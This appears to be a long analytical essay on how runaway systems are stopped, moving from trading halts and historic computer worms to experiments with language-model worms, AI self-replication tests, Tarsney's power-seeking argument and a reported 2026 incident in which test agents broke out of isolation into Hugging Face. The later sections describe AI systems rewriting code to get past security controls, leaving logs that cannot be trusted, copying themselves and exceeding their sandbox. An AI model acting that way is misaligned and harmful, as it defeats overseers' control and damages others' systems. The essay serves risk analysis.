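A trading halt stops the market long enough for buyers to come back. CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own system, but the regulators' report describes the same sequence. A halt can fail if it covers only part of a market. On the same afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture. Orders moved to other exchanges, and about two minutes later, according to CME Group, a share sold for one cent. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares that would apply across all markets.

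Trading halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, which made it harder to value the funds. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, apparently because investors were rushing to sell before a halt prevented them from doing so. The authorities abandoned the rule that evening.

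Pre-trade limits act earlier, checking each order before it leaves the firm. The American rule requires brokers to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits (Mondaq). Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. After 45 minutes the firm had about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would probably have stopped the router almost at once. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first case under the rule.

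Even a working limit may let too much through. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Limits at one firm also do not address a crash like the one in 2010, in which the harm came from how several firms' orders combined.

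Manual override depends more on the operator's skill than on the control itself. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an army briefing which said that operators had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board wanted crews to play a greater part in choosing targets. That would help only if crews had information besides the computer's own classification. It would also slow their response to a real missile, and a crew that waits an extra 30 seconds to protect a friendly pilot may lose the troops it is defending.

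Restricting where a machine can operate keeps it away from situations it handles badly, so people don't have to make a quick decision. Waymo decides which roads its cars may use, and after California's order it could take them off freeways. This works well as long as the map is accurate. But construction can close a permitted road overnight, and then the car has to recognise the closure itself.

All four remedies assume that the system does not try to avoid being stopped. Knight's router would have sent the same orders even if an engineer had been standing by to unplug it. People do try to avoid halts, as the Chinese investors did when they sold early. A trading program that adapted in the same way might split its orders to stay under a limit, or move them to another exchange before a pause began. Testing a halt on programs that do not adapt to it does not show whether it would stop one that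 does. Wiener saw the difficulty in 1960, when he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.

A system can get past a barrier with much less than that. The Waymo car needed only a destination, a blocked road and what looked like a way around. But it could not change the company's map of the roads where it was allowed to drive. A way to stop a system is therefore safest when the system cannot affect it and people know where the system is running. Knight took 45 minutes to check just eight servers.

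## Computer worms with fixed code

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Knight Capital knew which eight servers to check, but after someone releases a worm, nobody has a list of the infected machines, and their number grows while people look for the copies. Cane toads also multiply while people try to get rid of them, but they are animals, and companies resist their regulators only through their staff. Worms are probably the nearest precedent for an AI system that has got loose, because they are entirely software, act without anyone's approval and keep multiplying during the clean-up. However, a worm has no goals beyond the instructions in its code.

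### Machines that copy themselves

Samuel Butler guessed in 1863 that people might one day give machines the power to reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how in the late 1940s, and his colleague Arthur Burks finished von Neumann's book on the subject, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), after von Neumann died. A machine that copies itself from a description seems to need a description that contains the description, which must contain another, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one instruction tape in two ways. A building unit follows the tape to make the new machine. A copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit puts the duplicate inside the new machine.

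He wanted more than copying, since even crystals reproduce in a trivial sense. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he also required that offspring inherit changes to the tape, so that later generations could do harder things than the first. The worms of the past few decades don't meet that requirement in practice. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a random error in a program usually breaks it, so the ten-thousandth copy of a worm does what the first one did.

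The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where a worm would find computers that were idle at night, load itself onto them and divide a large calculation among them. One night they left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of computers dead. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted and crashed every machine that loaded it, while the worm kept spreading to new machines to replace those it had lost. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about this beforehand and had built in an emergency message that ordered every copy to stop. It worked at once, though it left 100 crashed machines around the building. They later added a separate program that monitored the network and could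 shut down any worm that grew past a set limit.

Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when somebody runs that program. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects nothing if the detector calls it a virus and infects other programs if the detector calls it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist. The same argument works for worms if "infects other programs" is replaced with "copies itself to other machines".

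This result still allows a detector that errs on the side of caution, such as one that blocks every program nobody has approved. Cohen also pointed out that people can detect any particular virus once they know about it, and that for any particular detector somebody can write a virus that gets past it. As long as a person has to write each new virus, defenders get some time between versions.

### Seven outbreaks

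| Worm | Date | Scale | What stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | 3,000 to 6,000 of about 60,000 computers on the internet | Fixes from university programmers, within about two days at most sites |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | A stop date in its own code, then patches |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | It ran out of vulnerable machines; filters and patches came later |
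| Conficker | From November 2008 | Several million computers | Patches, and a coalition that blocked many of the web addresses its copies checked |
| Stuxnet | Found in June 2010 | About 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran | Patches and antivirus software, then a stop date in 2012 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | A researcher registered a web address |
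| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Over $10 billion in damage | Companies disconnected their networks |

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how poor network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, explains that he meant the worm to go unnoticed. Each copy checked whether a new computer already had the worm, and moved on if the computer responded yes. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them always respond yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same computer. A computer that responded yes 70 times would pick up ten extra copies, and enough copies would make it stop working.

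Once Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help. Spafford recalls in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that programmers at Berkeley had a first set of remedies less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery. These also spread slowly because many sites had disconnected from the network for safety. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the American government's auditors, found no permanent damage but noted that a few changes to the program could have caused a great deal.

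The first version of Code Red, in July 2001, barely spread because its author had mistakenly made every copy try the same sequence of addresses. Somebody corrected this, and the new version began spreading rapidly on 19 July, more than three weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, puts the cost of recovering from Code Red and an unrelated successor at $2.6 billion. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight and flood the White House website with traffic. Officials anticipated the attack and, according to GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001), moved the site from an internet address ending in 91 to one ending in 92, so the worm couldn't find it.

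Unlike Morris, Conficker's creators built in a way to send new instructions to copies of their worm. Each copy checked 250 web addresses a day for these instructions. Security companies worked out the addresses in advance and registered them first, so in March 2009 the creators released a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day. The defenders then had to persuade more than a hundred registries around the world to block them. People devised all the strategy on both sides, and a copy that missed the update kept checking 250 addresses a day.

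Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and probably destroyed about a thousand of them. Journalists have traced it to the American and Israeli governments. Its programmers designed it to do damage only where it found industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz, so it caused little harm beyond cleanup costs on the tens of thousands of other computers it reached. They kept a good deal of control over what the copies did but much less over where they spread.

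WannaCry encrypted files for ransom and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. On the afternoon of the attack, a 22-year-old researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it for about $11 to track the infection. He didn't know that copies would shut down if they could connect to it. NotPetya came six weeks later, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and it recovered a crucial part of its network records only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before the worm could reach it.

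### The arithmetic of an outbreak

In the early stages a worm spreads much like a disease. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red with an equation that epidemiologists already used. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and i the share of them that the worm has infected. At the start, each infected machine finds K vulnerable machines per unit of time. Later on, a fraction i of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − i) new ones. There are Ni infected machines, so in a short time dt the number of new infections is

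$$N\,di=(N i)\,K(1-i)\,dt,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=K\,i\,(1-i).$$

The model assumes that copies choose their targets at random, that K is the same for every machine, and that nobody patches or disinfects anything during the outbreak. If i₀ is the share infected at the start, the solution is

$$\frac{i}{1-i}=\frac{i_0}{1-i_0}\,e^{Kt}.$$

The left side equals 1 when half the machines have the worm, so the time to reach half is

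$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{K}\,\ln\frac{1-i_0}{i_0}.$$

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Early growth is close to exponential, so K is ln 2 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. With one machine infected out of 75,000, the logarithm is ln 74,999, or about 11.2. Dividing that by the unrounded K gives 138 seconds, so Slammer should have infected half its targets in about 2.3 minutes and 90% of them in about 2.7.

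The worm's scanning speed gives a rough check on the figure of 0.08 victims a second per infected machine. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on. At least 75,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses led to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine should have found 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4.3 billion, or about 0.07 victims a second. The true number of vulnerable machines was probably higher than 75,000, which would bring the estimate closer to 0.08.

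The observed outbreak followed the curve closely at first, then levelled off abruptly. After about three minutes the copies were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, which left parts of the network with no capacity for more and slowed the worm's spread. Slammer still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and knocked out cash machines and a 911 centre's data terminals near Seattle.

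Many network operators were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick for a Friday night or weekend. The filters reduced the load on the network but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did not limit the number of infections. In the model, holding Slammer to 1% of its targets required finding a response and applying it everywhere within 81 seconds.

Cleaning machines faster doesn't help much either. If defenders remove the worm from infected machines at a rate r, and those machines can catch it again, the outbreak shrinks from the start only if r is greater than K. For Slammer, this means cleaning the average machine within about 12 seconds of its infection. Code Red had a K of about 1.8 per hour, so 33 minutes would have been enough, which people could conceivably have achieved with remarkable effort.

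Patching works better because it lowers K itself by leaving fewer vulnerable machines for random probes to find. When Code Red returned on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues measured a K of only 0.7, which suggests that people had fixed about 60% of the vulnerable machines since July. Moore and colleagues still counted 275,000 infected addresses that day, a drop of less than a quarter from July. The two measurements are hard to reconcile fully, though the August count covered a longer period of spreading, and address counts can be too high because internet providers reassign addresses.

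### What happened after release

Morris understood his worm better than anyone, yet he lost control of it within hours. The people who wrote Code Red and Slammer apparently never tried to regain control. Conficker's creators kept some control, at first through web addresses that each copy checked. After defenders began blocking those addresses, the creators could still reach the newer copies, which could pass updates directly to one another, and they sent out another version that way in April 2009.

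The worms also persisted long after their first outbreaks. Code Red should have died out in July 2001, when it was programmed to stop spreading, but some infected computers had clocks set to the wrong date and kept it going until it was scheduled to spread again. It was still coming back every month the following year. In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after defenders began blocking its web addresses, even though its creators had abandoned it. In August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins stopped the original WannaCry, a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

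Worms often did more damage than their creators seem to have intended, and the Morris worm is the clearest example. Stuxnet shows that this isn't inevitable. But a government can do far more testing than a graduate student can, and even Stuxnet became public largely because it spread to computers where its creators had no use for it.

Defenders eventually contained all seven worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that each worm exploits a set of flaws fixed when its author finishes it, so patching those flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. This explanation is mostly right. One fix worked against every copy of Slammer, and the copies could not respond to it. Code Red and Conficker improved only when people rewrote them, which gave defenders days or weeks to catch up. A worm that used a language model to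 write its own attacks would remove that delay.

But patching has a weaker record than Guan and colleagues imply. NotPetya could also spread with passwords that it collected from infected machines, so an unpatched computer could still infect a fully patched one on the same network. Patches for the flaws behind Slammer and WannaCry had been available for six months and two months when those worms appeared, but a great many people hadn't installed them. Luck also helped, because the creators of Code Red and Stuxnet had included stop dates, and WannaCry's had included its web address. Future creators could leave such things out.

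### Scoring a worm

| Property | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Full | Nobody approves individual infections |
| Goal-directedness | None to partial | Code Red went on using the White House's old address; the Morris worm could try four ways into a computer, but only those four |
| Replication | Full | Copies make working copies, generation after generation |
| Strategic adaptation | None; partial for Conficker | Conficker blocked access to a list of known security websites; no copy answered a defence that its authors hadn't foreseen |

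Morris's worm copied itself every seventh time a machine reported that it was already infected, whether or not the report was true. Morris chose this rule in advance to defeat programmers who set their machines to give false answers. The strategy was therefore Morris's, although the rule looks like strategic adaptation by the worm, which didn't change its behaviour in response to what those programmers did.

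Worms therefore don't contradict the revised first premise, that no past machine worked out how to defeat people's attempts to correct it. But they show how much trouble a program can cause without working anything out. Slammer was only 376 bytes long. It scored full marks for autonomy and replication, and those two properties were enough to put it beyond any human response.

### The careless-tool objection

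A sceptic could answer that a worm is only a tool that somebody used carelessly. People don't consider fire an agent just because someone who lights a bonfire in a dry field can't stop it from spreading.

Morris fits this description well. He got one number wrong, and a trial on an isolated network would probably have revealed the mistake. At his appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed and held that deliberately entering computers without permission was enough. The law held him responsible for what the worm did after he released it, which seems right, because nobody else had made any decision about it.

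More care would have reduced the harm, but it wouldn't by itself have let him stop the worm after release. For that he needed something like the emergency message at Xerox. But he wanted a worm that other programmers couldn't easily kill, and anyone who discovers a stop signal may be able to use it, as happened with WannaCry. Shoch and Hupp faced no such conflict at Xerox, because only the people who had written the worm were trying to kill it.

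NotPetya appears to have been deliberate. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The worm was disguised as ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back, so its creators presumably wanted destruction rather than money. It is less clear whether they meant to damage computers in Copenhagen as well as Kyiv. They may have wanted to punish any company that did business in Ukraine, in which case the worm did roughly what they hoped. But the Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day, which suggests that at least some of the spread was unplanned.

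The objection is right about goals, since both worms served ends that people had given them and neither acquired any others. But it offers no reassurance about control. NotPetya's creators had the resources of a state and knew they were releasing something destructive, yet once it was out they could no more confine it than Morris could confine his worm. How far it spread depended partly on its code and partly on whether thousands of strangers had patched their computers and separated their networks.

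## AI-driven worms and models that copy themselves

A worm that runs a language model could work out a new attack for each machine it reaches, without a person rewriting it. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, reported building one. They ran it only on a sealed network and left many details out of their paper so that nobody could easily rebuild it.

### The Toronto worm

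The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual servers, workstations and small connected devices running various versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting one copy of the worm with no information about the network and leaving it alone for seven days. The worm used an openly available language model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. It didn't depend on any company's online service, so no company could have cut off its access to the model.

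In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. The worm gained control of 70% of the network's 33 machines.

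Only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. Most failures happened because the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm made up for this by trying again, since a different copy could attack the same machine later. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one would succeed 82% of the time in three attempts and 97% of the time in six. The worm fell well short of that, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it than others.

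The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. Once the worm had the published information about these flaws, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a flaw soon after it is published leaves defenders much less time to patch than Slammer or WannaCry did.

It is harder to say how much of this adaptability came from the model. On its own, the model tended to repeat failed attacks, so the researchers wrote software that forced it to try something else. They also gave it ready-made tools for installing new copies. To that extent the researchers devised the strategy, as Morris devised the one-in-seven rule. But the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a machine's security controls, which nobody had told it to do. The researchers couldn't trust the worm's logs, so they had to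 check its progress independently. They also enforced the containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't interfere with it.

No fixed-code worm did anything like that. But the Toronto worm ran on a network with no antivirus software or active firewall, where every machine could reach every other, and nobody tried to remove it during a run. It found ways past unchanging defences, but nobody has tested it against defenders who change theirs, so it deserves only a partial score for strategic adaptation.

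### Days instead of seconds

The worm grew from one copy to about 21 in seven days. If it had grown at a steady rate, the time for each doubling would have been

$$\frac{7\ \text{days}}{\log_2 21}\approx\frac{7}{4.4}\approx 1.6\ \text{days}.$$

Slammer's infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times as fast as the Toronto worm's. The Toronto worm was slow because it had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target.

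The average doubling time of 1.6 days is rough, because the growth was closer to a straight line than to steady doubling. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. At that pace, it would go from one machine to two in eight hours but take more than three days to go from 10 to 20. A worm that kept doubling every 1.6 days would reach 75,000 machines, about as many as Slammer infected, in under four weeks, while one adding three machines a day would take almost 70 years. An experiment on 33 machines can't show which projection is closer, because a worm on such a small network soon runs out of easy targets.

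The times also somewhat overstate how fast a real worm would spread, because all the copies drew on a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. A real worm would have to run its model on machines it had captured. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured processor and started a new copy there in 69% of 32 attempts.

Slow spread should help defenders. By the same calculation that gave them 12 seconds to clean the average machine infected by Slammer, they would have about 2.3 days for a worm that doubles every 1.6 days. Many companies could do that if they knew which machines were infected. Slammer was easy to notice because it flooded the network, but a worm that spends days on each target could be much quieter. The Toronto worm left obvious traces, but Guan and colleagues point out that this was only because they deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

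A cleaned machine may also be reinfected. Any surviving copy of an adaptive worm can attack it again, and if the original hole is closed, the worm can look for a weak password or a badly configured program instead. Defenders therefore have to deal with all of a machine's weaknesses, including some they don't know about.

Measures that don't depend on knowing the weakness should hold up better, such as dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of AI agents that can pass harmful instructions to one another. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but because each also infects the other, every generation of infections ends up 1.092 times as large as the last. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists on them cuts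 that factor to 0.381, and the outbreak dies out.

AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, calls the two uses "mirrors of each other" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). That is probably true of finding flaws, but it is less true of fixing them, because somebody still has to install the patch.

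### Tests of self-copying

Most other experiments have left out the break-ins and tested only whether a model can copy itself. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", the usual name for the wider ability to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new problems.

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that a model from Meta had made running copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90%. Anyone could already download both models, so neither had to steal a guarded file to copy itself. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an assessment on LessWrong, found the result plausible but noted that both models were weaker than the best of the time, and that the experiment didn't technically meet the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an independent organisation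 that evaluates AI models. In a larger study the following March, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves under certain prompts.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication yet, though the models could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. This is compatible with the previous result because the institute required more. Its tasks covered obtaining computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to them for a long time. Models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled with the last two.

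A weakness in one part matters a great deal when a system needs every part. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 41% of the time. The institute warned that a model could succeed at every separate task and still fail at the whole process.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, which tested the complete sequence. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Outside experts thought it was still too soon to panic.

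### Fifteen television boxes

The largest models need data centres, where their operators can switch them off. The AI company Anthropic investigated whether a model could copy itself without a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, concluded that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens. They expected such a worm to take days to double in number, but it would have no central point to shut down.

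The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters (weights) across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. If an attack on one machine needed 300 replies of 500 tokens each, it would take about four and a half days. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news account of the research, estimates that two million such boxes, roughly the number in Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. Their combined computing power would only equal that of about 40 data-centre chips.

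In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that the researchers stated. First, the devices had an open connection that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on what would happen in reality. Second, the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. The copies could not have continued without that server, so this was only partial replication.

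Smaller models managed individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that a smaller model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if such models kept improving at their past rate.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers let small models leave notes for later copies. The success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes only crudely meet von Neumann's requirement that offspring inherit changes, since the model itself stays the same, but later copies did get better at the task.

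### What the sceptics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target machines unlocked. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

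Kurtzer is right that getting into an unsecured machine doesn't show that a model can break into a secured one. The Toronto worm did break into machines, but only ones with planted weaknesses. Nobody has shown that one system can both break into television boxes and run on them. Zhou and Freeman concede this in a line quoted by Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". When Saxton put a model with only one billion parameters on the small computer that controls some of his home and gave it a list of three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

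Outside laboratories, the evidence covers only separate parts of the danger. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers had the company's Claude Code program carry out 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign, but the program isn't reported to have copied itself. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a related danger, in which a message activates hidden instructions that many AI agents already carry. He found real incidents of separate steps in this process, including agents that crossed boundaries on their own, but none of the whole process.

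There appears to be no public record of a worm running its own language model and spreading through real networks. That is somewhat reassuring, because the Toronto team needed only a model that anyone could download, so others could have tried the same thing. The reassurance is limited, though, because defenders can't count on noticing a slow worm that tries to hide.

### Where the goal came from

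Kurtzer's remark that the programs had been told to spread also applies to experiments other than Anthropic's. Guan and colleagues gave their worm the goal of taking over as many machines as possible. By rewriting its own code, it found a new way to do this, which is good evidence of goal-directedness, but the researchers had chosen the goal. The Fudan systems are a slightly harder case, because Pan and colleagues also reported that the systems sometimes copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Even that needn't involve an unintended goal, since copying can be a step towards a task that a person set.

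These experiments therefore did not test whether an AI system would start spreading in pursuit of a goal of its own. The answer matters much more before a worm is released than afterward, when people cleaning infected machines face the same worm either way. As long as a person has to choose to launch the worm, the police can look for that person, and fear of prosecution or of damaging their own side's computers may deter some people. An AI system that began trying to copy itself without anyone intending it would not need anyone to make that choice.

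## Whether present AI systems pursue goals of their own

In the AI worm experiments, researchers chose the goal and the system found ways to pursue it, but Premise 2 of Harari's argument is about goals that nobody chose. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real computer systems that nobody meant them to touch, so there is now much more evidence about the premise than a year earlier. But people mean different things by a system's "own" goal.

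### Three senses of "its own"

Suppose a manager tells a bookkeeper to cut an office's costs, and she cancels the fire insurance. Cancelling it was her own goal in the sense that nobody else intended it, although it served the goal the manager had given her. Arthur Samuel would have called it a subsidiary intention. If she later moves to a job unrelated to costs and still cancels every policy she can find, she has kept the goal after leaving the task behind. And if she would cancel a policy even when that raised costs, she wants to cancel policies for its own sake.

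Each sense has its own test. For the first, an observer compares what the system pursues with what people asked for. For the second, someone ends the task and checks whether the system carries on. For the third, someone removes the goal's usefulness for other ends and checks whether the system still pursues it. A goal can pass one test and fail another. If a developer deliberately trained a model to value honesty for its own sake, that goal could pass the third test but would fail the first, because the developer intended it.

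Premise 2 requires only the first sense. The other two matter because they affect how people can regain control. If the bookkeeper's only aim is to save money, the manager can stop her by withdrawing the instruction to save it. That won't work if she wants to cancel policies for some other reason, and she may then have a motive for hiding what she does.

Behavior that seems to pass all three tests may still not reflect a goal. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator. Nobody intended this, and it served no purpose in those tasks. But Alexander doesn't mention anyone removing the calculator to see whether the model would look for another, so the habit is as likely to be a reflex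 as a goal.

### Why almost any goal might lead to others

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that an AI system could arrive at unintended goals from almost any starting point. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out their case and later versions of it, the argument has four steps:

1. Some things help with a very wide range of goals. They include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and gaining information and resources. A robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has destroyed it.
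2. An agent that is good at choosing means to its ends will therefore tend to pursue these things, whatever its ends are. They are instrumental goals, pursued because they help with something else.
3. Developers can't be very confident of having removed this tendency before they release a system, because intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals and because it may be hard to give a system the goals they want.
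4. An agent with superhuman abilities that sought power would put humanity in danger.

Tarsney examines only the first two steps and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. He treats the things listed in step 1 as forms of power and asks whether an agent with unknown goals would probably choose more power.

Tarsney represents the agent's future as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Every strategy produces what he calls a lottery, a probability for each possible final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Since nobody knows the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the values it gives to outcomes at random. Every outcome is equally likely to be the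 favourite, any pattern of values is possible, and the agent almost certainly cares which outcome it gets.

Write L(t) for the set of lotteries available from position t. Tarsney proves that if position i offers everything position j offers and something more, the agent is more likely to choose i:

$$\mathcal{L}(t_j)\subset\mathcal{L}(t_i)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{agent chooses } t_i)>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

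An agent is never worse off with a larger set of options, because it can still do whatever it would have done with the smaller one, and for some goals it is better off. Suppose one door lets the agent pick outcome A or B, and a second door lets it pick A, B or C. Suppose also that it has a single favourite, equally likely to be any of the three. If the favourite is C, it takes the second door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it chooses at random. It therefore takes the second door two times in three (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2).

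When the larger set of options extends past the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. It will also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that set. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

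The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had objected that a similar definition of power makes it true by definition, and so uninteresting, that power is useful. The result about accepting risk partly answers this objection. But Tarsney agrees that real options are rarely this simple, since almost every choice rules something out. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

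A case with four outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, rather than avoiding it five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Which position offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

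These gaps matter a great deal when an agent faces strong rivals, as present AI agents do, because seeking power is then risky and uses up resources. They matter less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. Present agents' goals also come from training and instructions rather than a random draw, and Tarsney allows that training could leave them with little interest in power.

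The argument doesn't establish premise 2 by itself, and it gives no reason to think that an AI system would want power for its own sake. But it does make the first sense of "its own" easy to satisfy. An agent that is good at choosing means, given a hard enough task, may start looking for access, information and allies that the person who set the task never meant it to have.

### The Hugging Face incident

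This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is the best account of what the agents did and why.

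OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to extract a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to be cut off from the internet and from the others. It had switched off safeguards that would normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

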